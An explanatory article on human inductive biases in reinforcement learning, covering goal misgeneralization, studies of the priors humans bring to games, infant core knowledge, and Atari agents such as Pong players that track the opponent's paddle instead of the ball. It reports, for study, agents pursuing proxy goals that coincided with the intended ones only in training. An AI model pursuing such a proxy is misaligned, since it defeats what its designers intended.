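# Human inductive biases in reinforcement learning agents

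## What is an inductive bias, and why does a learning agent need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a score set by its designers. The agent adjusts its behaviour to raise this score without being told how to do the task. This has worked well for board games, video games and some kinds of robot control. But an agent may earn full reward for reasons that hold only in the situations it trained on, and then fail when someone changes a detail, sometimes even when the change makes the task easier.

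People tend to cope better with such changes, and one explanation is that they bring assumptions to a new task. For instance, they assume that a game screen shows objects and that things which look alike act alike. These assumptions are examples of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one explanation over another when both fit its data equally well. A human inductive bias is one that people bring to a new task, whether innate or learned earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) call for "integrating human inductive biases to align RL [reinforcement learning] agents with task structure".

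### States, actions and rewards

An agent might be trained in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It starts in cell 4 and can step left or right. When it reaches a target, it receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. In every training attempt, the target is in cell 7, at the right end.

The standard way to write down such a task is as a Markov decision process, the subject of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent observes a state (here, where it stands and where the target is) and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. One function describes the whole environment:

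$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s',\ R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a\}$$

This is the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

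$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that walks straight to cell 7 gets its reward on the third step, so if $\gamma$ is 0.9, its return is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. The formalism does not specify how experience in some states should affect what the agent does in states it has never visited.

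### Why data alone do not settle the matter

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell addressed the general form of that problem in 1980. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples seen so far, and argued that a learner without a bias cannot generalise. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the difficulty to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed, and restates Mitchell's result that learning without such biases can do no better than memorisation.

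A learner with no preference among hypotheses can only repeat what it has already observed. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, imagine a learner that must work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees that a small blue cube is stable and that a small red sphere rolls off. If blocks differ only in size, colour and shape, with two options for each, there are eight possible blocks and $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort them into stable and unstable. The two examples rule out all but 64 of these hypotheses. For any block the learner has not seen, 32 of the remaining hypotheses class it as stable and 32 as unstable. A third example halves the number of hypotheses but leaves the same tie for every block still unseen.

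A bias breaks the tie. If the learner considers only shape, the only hypothesis that fits both examples is that cubes are stable and spheres are not. If it prefers size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, which a small blue sphere would disprove. So the learner needs some bias, but which bias is right depends on the world. On this point, Gordon and Desjardins mention the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which state that no learner does better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. One learner may still do better than another on the problems that actually occur.

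### Two rules for one corridor

In the corridor, "go right" and "go to the target" produce identical steps throughout training, and both earn 0.81 every time. Each rule is the best response to a different hypothesis about where the reward comes from: $h_R$, that it comes from reaching the right end, or $h_T$, that it comes from touching the target. Bayes' rule describes how a learner should revise its belief in a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$:

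$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any data, and $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for the other gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(h_T \mid d)}{P(h_R \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid h_T)}{P(d \mid h_R)} \times \frac{P(h_T)}{P(h_R)}$$

Because the target is always in cell 7, touching it and reaching the right end are the same event. Whatever the agent does, both hypotheses assign the same probability to its observations. The middle ratio is therefore 1 for a single attempt and $1^n = 1$ for $n$ attempts, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If a learner starts with odds of nine to one in favor of the right end over the target, its odds are still nine to one after a million attempts. Griffiths (2010) makes the general point that when hypotheses account for the observations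 equally well, a learner can choose between them only by its inductive biases.

If we move the target to cell 1, an agent following "go to the target" turns left and again earns 0.81, while an agent following "go right" walks to cell 7, finds it empty, and earns nothing. Moving the target to cell 6 would not have distinguished the two rules, because an agent heading right reaches cell 6 on the way. One unrewarded trip to the right end would be enough to rule out $h_R$, but in the usual test the policy is no longer being updated by then.

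Most deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policy is a large neural network, do not compute posteriors, so Bayes' rule is an idealisation here, but two hypotheses can still fit an agent's training equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that both do well in training but behave differently at test. Which one training arrives at depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from. Goal misgeneralisation is the bad outcome, in which the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real case using a video-game level with a coin at the end. They expect an agent to learn the unintended goal when that goal rests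 on features that are simpler or that the network's biases favour. "Go right" is about as simple as a policy can be, because the agent can follow it without looking at anything.

A few counterexamples in training may not help much either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in a maze, where the true goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy is "go to the corner". They call a layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. They write that such layouts "never offer a training signal" against pursuing the proxy. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training layouts do distinguish the two goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that chases the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those layouts, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training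 can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at one that chases the proxy. With the target on the left in one corridor out of a thousand, "go right" loses less than 0.001 of average return.

The two rules differ in how they relate to the task structure, meaning the objects, relations, causes and goals that determine which actions succeed. In the corridor, the task structure is a target, its position relative to the agent, and the fact that touching it brings reward. The right end is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct action in training but isn't the reason the action is correct. A task-aligned policy bases its choices on the task structure, so it still works when such cues change. Blüml and colleagues describe this as selecting the right action for the right reasons. Which cue counts as a shortcut depends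 partly on what the designer intended. If the designer had wanted an agent that walks to the right-hand wall, the target would have been the shortcut, and the training data would have been the same.

### Other meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" can confuse readers because neighbouring fields use it differently, and *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that writers do not always define it. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) distinguish inductive bias from unfairness and from cognitive bias. A hiring program is unfair if it marks down applicants from a particular group. A cognitive bias, in psychology, is a departure from rational judgement, as when people ignore how common a disease is when they interpret a test result. An inductive bias implies neither prejudice nor error, but a cognitive bias becomes an inductive bias when it is built into a learning algorithm. Fabi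 and Hagendorff propose doing this deliberately with some human cognitive biases, arguing that mental shortcuts can outperform elaborate calculation when information is scarce and the future differs from the past.

### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias rules out some hypotheses entirely. In Bayesian terms, it sets their prior probability to zero, so no amount of evidence can make them probable. A soft bias only makes hypotheses less likely at the start, so enough evidence can overturn it.

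An engineer could give the corridor agent either a hard or a soft bias. For the hard version, the engineer builds the network so that a mirror-image picture must always produce the mirror-image action. The network then cannot represent the rule "go right", because it would have to go left in the mirrored corridor. Training with the target on the right therefore also determines what the agent does when the target is on the left. For the soft version, the engineer leaves the network free and adds a penalty whenever its behaviour breaks the symmetry. "Go to the target" incurs no penalty and "go right" does, so training favours the first rule when both earn equal reward. If left and right did differ, for example because the floor sloped, the rewards could outweigh the penalty.

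Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since real data often obey a symmetry only approximately. His running example is a polynomial $f(x, w) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ fitted to points on a graph. The hard approach allows only low powers of $x$. The soft approach allows high powers and charges more for them, by minimising

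$$-\log p(y \mid f(x, w)) + \sum_j \lambda^j w_j^2, \qquad \lambda > 1$$

where the left-hand term measures how badly the curve fits. If the points lie on a straight line, the straight line wins because it fits and costs least. If they do not, the curve can bend. There is something to be said for hard biases too. A soft one yields to the training data, and when a shortcut fits those data slightly better than the intended rule, yielding is the wrong thing to do.

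The older case for restriction rests on the bias-variance trade-off. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. "Bias" here has a statistical meaning, the systematic error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relation. Variance is how much the prediction jumps about from one training set to another. A strong inductive bias usually lowers variance, so the learner needs fewer examples, at the risk of systematic error if the assumption is off. Textbooks often drew the moral that flexible models overfit, and Wilson disputes it. A model can be as flexible as one likes and still have low variance, provided it prefers simple solutions. He cites an established bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error of a hypothesis exceeds its error on $n$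 training examples by no more than

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible errors. The prior of the chosen hypothesis enters the bound, and the number of alternatives does not. But a guarantee of this sort covers only new cases drawn the same way as the training cases. It would vouch for both corridor rules, correctly, and would be silent about a target that moves.

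### Four places to put a bias

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the sources of a deep network's inductive bias: its architecture, starting weights, optimisation algorithm, training and stopping procedures, regularisation (penalties such as Wilson's) and loss function. For a designer who wants to give an agent a particular human assumption, it is more useful to think of four places to put it.

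An agent's inductive bias comes partly from its input representation and the network that processes it. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares a fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output independently, with a convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the whole image. The convolutional layer assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A designer can go further and give the agent a list of objects with their properties instead of pixels. The list might read "agent at 4, target at 7" in the corridor. This makes "go to the target" easier to learn, although a policy can still ignore its input and go right.

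Some agents also learn a model of the world, an approximation to $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, and plan by simulating the results of their actions. The bias is in what the model can express. If its rules can mention only kinds of objects and contacts between them, it can represent "touching a target gives reward" but not "cell 7 gives reward", so when the target moves, the planner turns left to reach it.

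Designers can also build in their assumptions through training data and extra objectives. A designer who knows that the target's location is incidental can scatter targets along the corridor, so that the evidence favours $h_T$. Strictly speaking, this replaces a bias with data, but the choice of what to vary rests on a human assumption about what matters. Battaglia and colleagues count augmented data and training curricula among the inductive biases of deep learning. An extra objective might require the network to predict where the target is, which forces it to encode the target's position but does not force the policy to use that information.

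Finally, a designer could change the reward, giving the agent a little for every step closer to the target. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against using reward to convey knowledge of how to do a task. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. The chapter recommends instead putting such knowledge in the initial policy or the initial estimates of how good each state is. The corridor also presents another problem. As long as the target stays in cell 7, every step towards it is also a step to the right, so no reward based on what the agent does can favour one rule over the other.

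## Which assumptions do people bring to a new task?

To give an agent human assumptions, a designer first has to find out what they are and which matter most. People rarely notice what they take for granted, so asking them reveals little. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a video game to make one kind of prior knowledge at a time useless, and measured how much worse people played.

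"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders and crosses brick platforms to reach a princess. Forty people finished it without instructions in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with textures that gave no hint of what anything was, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

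### Hiding one assumption at a time

The main experiment used a larger game. The player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The player receives the only reward, +1, at the door, and touching the creature, landing on a spike or falling off the lowest platform resets the game. The researchers redrew the game in several ways but kept the same underlying structure, reward and shortest solution. For each version, they recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Players knew the arrow keys were the controls but didn't know the goal, and they had up to 30 minutes. The table gives the averages that Dubey and colleagues report.

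| What the new version hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings, reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and visual similarity | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meanings and objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
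| Meanings, affordances, similarity and objects | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

The researchers hid the objects' meanings by replacing the key, door, spikes, creature and ladders with blocks of plain colour. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People had been using the pictures to guess where the reward came from, and the prior served the same purpose in the corridor. Misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did. When the dangers looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders like fire, and the key and door like spikes and enemies, players took an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 with plain blocks.

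An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. The researchers hid affordances by filling the empty space with textures that resembled platforms and ladders, so players could not see where the solid parts were. A player who had found one platform could still look for others with the same texture. The next version prevented this by giving every platform and ladder its own texture. Players could no longer apply what they had learned at the bottom of the screen higher up, and they remained slow until they reached the door.

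In the version that hid objects, coloured blocks covered every space on the platforms, and most of them did nothing. When only a few blocks are visible, they stand out, and players use them as subgoals. Players couldn't do this with dozens of decoys, and they died six times as often as in the original game.

With all of these cues hidden, the players' paths looked almost random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from \$1 to \$2.25, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. Since people who quit have no completion time, 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was.

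Two further versions kept the game's images unchanged. In one, the researchers rotated the whole game window by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways. In the other, they reversed the arrow keys. People took close to three minutes on each, with no significant difference between the two. Rotating the window also turns every ladder and platform on its side, so that version does not isolate people's assumptions about gravity.

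Dubey and colleagues use these results to rank the priors about objects. The assumption that visibly distinct things are worth exploring comes first, followed by the assumption that things that look alike act alike. Knowledge of objects' meanings and affordances comes next, and knowledge of how to operate particular objects comes last.

Some parts of this ranking are better supported than others. The version without objects also lacked meanings, and the version without similarity also lacked affordances. With those effects subtracted, hiding objects added 3.4 minutes and removing similarity added 2.9, a small difference. Objects rank first mainly because players died more often without them, an average of 20.2 times compared with 14.8 without similarity. Knowledge of how to use objects ranks last based on a single change, a ladder that players could climb only by pressing up and then alternating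 left and right, and on the argument that people must recognise an object before they can know how to use it. There is stronger evidence that general assumptions about objects and similarity matter more than specific facts, such as that keys open doors.

### The same changes tried on an agent

The redrawn screens were also busier, so people may have been slower because the picture was harder to read. Dubey and colleagues tested this possibility with an agent that had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. If clutter were the problem, the agent should slow down too.

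Their full game was too hard for any agent available to them, so they redrew the small robot game in the same ways. Because A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did not come close to solving even this game in 10 million steps, they used a curiosity-driven agent, which gives itself extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to this agent, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of interactions it needed.

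The researchers attribute this exception to the agent's convolutional network. Because the network uses shared filters, what it learns about one platform carries over to others that look the same. If this is right, engineers had built one of the human assumptions into the agent's architecture. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, which would take a second agent whose network lacks the shared filters. The reported figures average only five successful runs, so they leave out any failures, and a modest effect of clutter could go unnoticed. Still, clutter is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown in human players, who took about four times as long without similarity and affordances and more than twice as long without meanings.

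### What infants expect of objects, agents, number and space

Some of these assumptions appear very early in life. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that the human mind builds on a few systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, agents, number and space, each with its own principles and limits. They reject both the view that the mind is a single general-purpose learning device and the view that it is a collection of hundreds of specialised ones.

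Three principles govern the object system. Objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and affect one another only when they touch (contact). Infants can keep track of about three objects at a time. Spelke (1994) counts an infant as knowing a principle if the infant uses it to infer something the infant cannot perceive. Researchers usually test this by timing how long infants look, since infants look longer at a change they did not expect.

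*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes one such experiment, in which four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind another object. The researchers then took that object away to reveal either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The infants expected a single rod if the visible ends had moved together, but had no expectation either way if the rod had stood still. In another experiment, a toy duck and a shoe came out alternately from behind a screen. Ten-month-olds showed no surprise when the researchers removed the screen and only one object was there, although they could tell a duck from a shoe. Infants seem to count objects by how they move before they count them by what they are. This fits the game results, in which the general concept of an object helped players more than knowing what a particular object was.

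Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, but they do not attribute goals to the movements of lifeless things. Their sense of number is approximate. When matching sounds to objects, newborns can distinguish four from twelve but not four from eight. By six months, infants can distinguish sets that differ by a ratio of two to one. Small children also show knowledge of space. When they lose their bearings in a room, they search for a hidden toy by the distances and directions of the walls and ignore landmarks such as a brightly coloured wall. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) adds a possible fifth system, for telling members of one's own group from outsiders. By 2024 Spelke's list had six systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

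Spelke also discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system might work like the physics engine of a video game, which computes where every object will be at the next moment. Such a model can be run forwards to predict where a hidden object will reappear, or backwards, using Bayes' rule, to infer properties that nobody can see, such as an object's weight. In reinforcement learning terms, infants would have part of a world model before they had explored much of the world.

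Dubey and colleagues noticed that their ranking matches the order in which children acquire this knowledge. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. Children come to recognize individual objects rapidly at 18 to 24 months, and at about 18 months they can tell whether a drop is a step they can walk down or a cliff. The match is suggestive, but four items are too few for a strong test, since a random ordering would put objects first and similarity second one time in twelve.

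The dates also depend on how researchers measure. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, which Spelke recounts, crawling infants already refused to move onto glass above an apparent drop. Brain imaging has since moved one of the other dates earlier. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 101 awake two-month-olds looking at pictures from twelve categories. Activity in the infants' visual cortex already differed by category, and it separated animate from inanimate things, a distinction that does not show in infants' looking behaviour until about ten months. The animate-inanimate pattern was weak at two months, when its correlation with an idealised division into the two classes was 0.20, compared with 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. This activity does not show that infants can use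 the differences between categories to predict anything, so objects may still come before meanings in what infants do. But the sequence behind the comparison with the game no longer holds for what their brains represent.

### Causes, goals and knowledge from earlier tasks

Adults playing an unfamiliar game also assume that events have causes they can find. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games played on coloured grids without instructions. One player guessed that drawing a certain yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it, and checked where the character landed. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the player retraced earlier moves, tried other patterns, and then proposed that the character's size affected where it landed.

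Some of what these players knew came from outside the game. In 37 of 144 completed games (25.7%), they compared something on the screen to something familiar. One player, for example, took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea after trying it. Players also understood 57 of 1,425 rules (4%) before seeing them operate. For instance, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal and headed for it before finding out what it did. The 4% figure may understate how much players assumed, because the researchers could count only what players said or plainly acted on. If Spelke is right that core knowledge works unconsciously, players would not mention assumptions such as that objects are solid. Liu and colleagues also analysed only completed games, so assumptions that seriously misled players are probably under-represented.

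In half of the completed games, players described a mechanism roughly, without its exact conditions, timing or size. One player said that an enemy was following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how many moves it lagged behind. Such a rough rule is a useful bias because a player can form it from a few observations and still use it to choose the next move.

People apply their understanding of goals to other players as well as to characters on the screen. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) discusses Frostbite, an Atari game that people learn quickly. Someone who watches an expert play it can infer what the expert wants, believes and intends, even if the expert isn't trying to teach. Lake and colleagues call this ability intuitive psychology. They allow that a deep learning system with no concept of a goal might approximate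 an infant's version of it after an enormous amount of training, but they doubt that people learn it that way.

Players who have no idea what to do still do not act at random. In Liu and colleagues' study, 49.2% of the actions that served to gather information tested a specific idea, and 40.6% explored something unfamiliar with no idea in mind. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* suggests that novelty guides this second kind of exploration. The study fitted four learning algorithms to two-thirds of its participants and used each to predict the choices of the rest. For most people, the novelty-seeking algorithm was by far the most probable explanation, ahead of the information-seeking one. This agrees with how Dubey's players headed for whatever stood out.

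People also form assumptions while they are doing a task and carry them to the next choice. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv, asks what value a person should expect from an option that he or she has never tried. Their answer is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns about the options as a group as well as one by one. In a simple case, the values of the options scatter around a common mean $\mu$ that the learner does not know. After seeing data $d$ from some options, the learner's expectation for a new one is

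$$E[v_{\text{new}} \mid d] = E[\mu \mid d]$$

Suppose three options have given rewards of 7, 8 and 9. A learner who assumes that the options' rewards vary around a common mean $\mu$, and has no strong prior belief about its value, expects about 8 from a fourth option. An algorithm that stores a separate value for each option, and starts each at zero, predicts a reward of zero. In two experiments, Gershman and Niv found evidence that people learn this kind of structure and use it to judge new options.

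People also reuse policies that worked before. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave participants a two-step decision task and kept changing which features earned reward. Participants who learned the task behaved as if they compared their earlier successful policies and chose the one that would do best under the new rewards, rather than planning afresh after every change. This pattern appeared in three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one.

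Together these assumptions help people solve new games even when nothing on the screen looks familiar. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 32 adults who learned new games in a brain scanner, with plain colours instead of pictures. The colours gave no clue to what things meant, but people could still use their assumptions about objects and similarity, the two that Dubey and colleagues rank highest. With 60 seconds for each level, participants solved 75% of the levels they faced, from 49% in the hardest game to 93% in the easiest. Deep reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more experience.

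Averages like these hide large differences between people. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. One of the games required players to try combinations of objects systematically. A quarter of the participants did so and were about as efficient as a computer model built for such games, while 40% solved fewer than two of the game's four levels. In another game, which required quick planning to protect allies, the median participant solved no levels. It is therefore a simplification to speak of "the human bias", at least for exploration strategies.

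### Where the assumptions come from

Researchers disagree about how much of this is innate. Spelke holds that core knowledge works from birth, and her best evidence comes from newborn infants and from chicks that were newly hatched or raised under controlled conditions. Some of them could perceive the full shape of a partly hidden object with little or no visual experience. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling such knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. Spelke does suggest a possible mechanism. Before birth, the brains of mice produce activity that resembles the flow of images across a moving eye, and similar activity might simulate solid moving bodies. The brain would then be training itself on data it generated, which neither "innate" nor "learned" describes very well.

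Other critics, including Margolis and Laurence (2024) in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree with Spelke that some concepts are innate but think her list of six systems leaves too much out. Spelke also claims that the systems for agents and for social beings do not share information before about ten months of age, so younger infants cannot understand social goals. *Core morality?* (2023) reviews evidence that younger infants can understand them.

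The strongest recent evidence for learning comes from *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network was given one frame and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest. Afterwards the researchers shifted a small patch of an image and looked at which other pixels the network predicted would move with it. Those pixels marked the boundaries of objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels did, so the network had learned something like cohesion from video. It also scored close to perfect on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports things. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked nearly as well.

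Aw and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that infants need extensive inborn knowledge of objects. They acknowledge building in a good deal themselves, including the network's design and the procedures for extracting its answers. The physics test also left out object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, which is central to Spelke's account. The recordings start at about five months of age, whereas some of the abilities in question appear in newborns. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary visual experience contains enough information to learn cohesion, but not that infants learn it that way. The first point may be more useful to someone building an agent, since an assumption that a network can learn from a few hundred hours of video does not need to be written in by hand.

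Other assumptions come from culture and experience with games. People have to learn that a key opens a door and that a princess is worth reaching, and the Mario pipe comes from a particular series of games. Dubey and colleagues also mention assumptions they did not test, including that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. In the corridor, that last assumption would favour "go right" over "go to the target", so an experienced player might begin with the same unhelpful preference as the agent. Language-model agents learn from what people have written, and they drew on outside analogies in 21.8% of the successful ARC-AGI-3 runs that Liu and colleagues examined, so human writing can evidently pass on some of people's assumptions.

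It is less clear whether the game results hold across cultures. Some evidence that core knowledge is universal comes from two Amazonian peoples whose languages have few number words. Spelke and Kinzler report that the Pirahã track objects with the usual limit on how many they can follow, and that the Mundurukú compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults and can use geometric information in pictures. The game studies draw on a narrower range of people. Dubey and colleagues recruited all their players on Mechanical Turk, Liu and colleagues used a similar site called Prolific, and the adults in the brain scanner were between 19 and 36. Someone who had never seen a platform game might gain little from the original pictures, so hiding their meanings might barely affect how that person plays. If the assumptions about objects and similarity do go back to infancy, the effects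 of hiding those should vary less between groups. Running the redrawn games with people who have never played such games would test this directly.

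## What do agents learn when they lack human biases?

In Pong, each player uses a paddle to try to hit a ball past the other. People watch the ball when they play. Deep reinforcement learning agents beat the game's built-in opponent by a wide margin, but many do it by watching the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody had noticed this before, although Pong is among the simplest games researchers use.

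The shortcut works because the game keeps moving the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two was 99.6%. An agent that lines up its own paddle with the opponent's will therefore nearly always be in the right place to meet the ball. The opponent's paddle may also be easier to track than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. The training data in the corridor favoured neither the intended rule nor the shortcut, but in Pong they may slightly favour the shortcut.

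The researchers built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It receives a list of objects, computes relations such as distances and speeds, and picks its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. The tree showed that in Pong, the agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for their agent and for ordinary pixel-based agents. An agent trained without any information about the opponent did well, so the game is still playable in this form.

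### Why the importance maps misled people

An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice of action. Maps of Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like good evidence that the agents understood the game.

But such a map shows where the relevant pixels are, not how the agent uses them. An agent could base its paddle's height on the opponent's paddle and use the ball only for timing, and the map might look the same. People would look at the ball to meet it, so when they see it highlighted, they assume the agent does the same. Removing the opponent was a better test because it took away the opponent's paddle as a cue while leaving the ball.

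Removing the opponent from the screen is an imperfect test because the screen then looks unlike anything in training, and a network may fail on an unfamiliar picture whatever rule it has learned. A cleaner experiment would keep both paddles in view and remove only the correlation between the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball.

### Making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues ran that experiment as part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most variations make a game simpler, which makes an agent's failures easier to interpret. In Freeway, for example, the player walks a chicken across a ten-lane road. If an agent does worse when the cars speed up, it may have learned the wrong rule, or it may know the right rule but have too little time to follow it. But if it does worse when the cars stand still, lack of time can't be the reason.

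The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers could not rewrite the rules and instead changed values in a game's working memory as it ran. In Pong, they located the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. The value is positive when the ball is heading for the agent, and while it is, their program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent then stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. Both paddles stay on the screen, but the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is going.

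Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and could not learn any further. DQN is the algorithm that first learned to play many Atari games from pixels, PPO is a widely used later one, and IMPALA is designed for training on many machines at once and has a more complex network. To compare games with different scoring, the researchers measured each player's lead over random play and calculated how much of it the player gained or lost:

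$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $S$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, on the old and new versions. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 on both versions. The PPO agent went from 18 to −15, so its lead over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. DQN did about as badly, going from 19 to −15. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, a change of −10% in its lead, so it seems to have relied much less on the opponent's paddle.

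### People and agents on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues consider a variation of a game easier if people do at least as well on it as on the original. To test their variations against this standard, they recruited players online for 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. The main text mentions both 128 and 134 participants. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble.

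The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variation for eight of the 15 games.

| Game | What changed | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Pong | Opponent freezes after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
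| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

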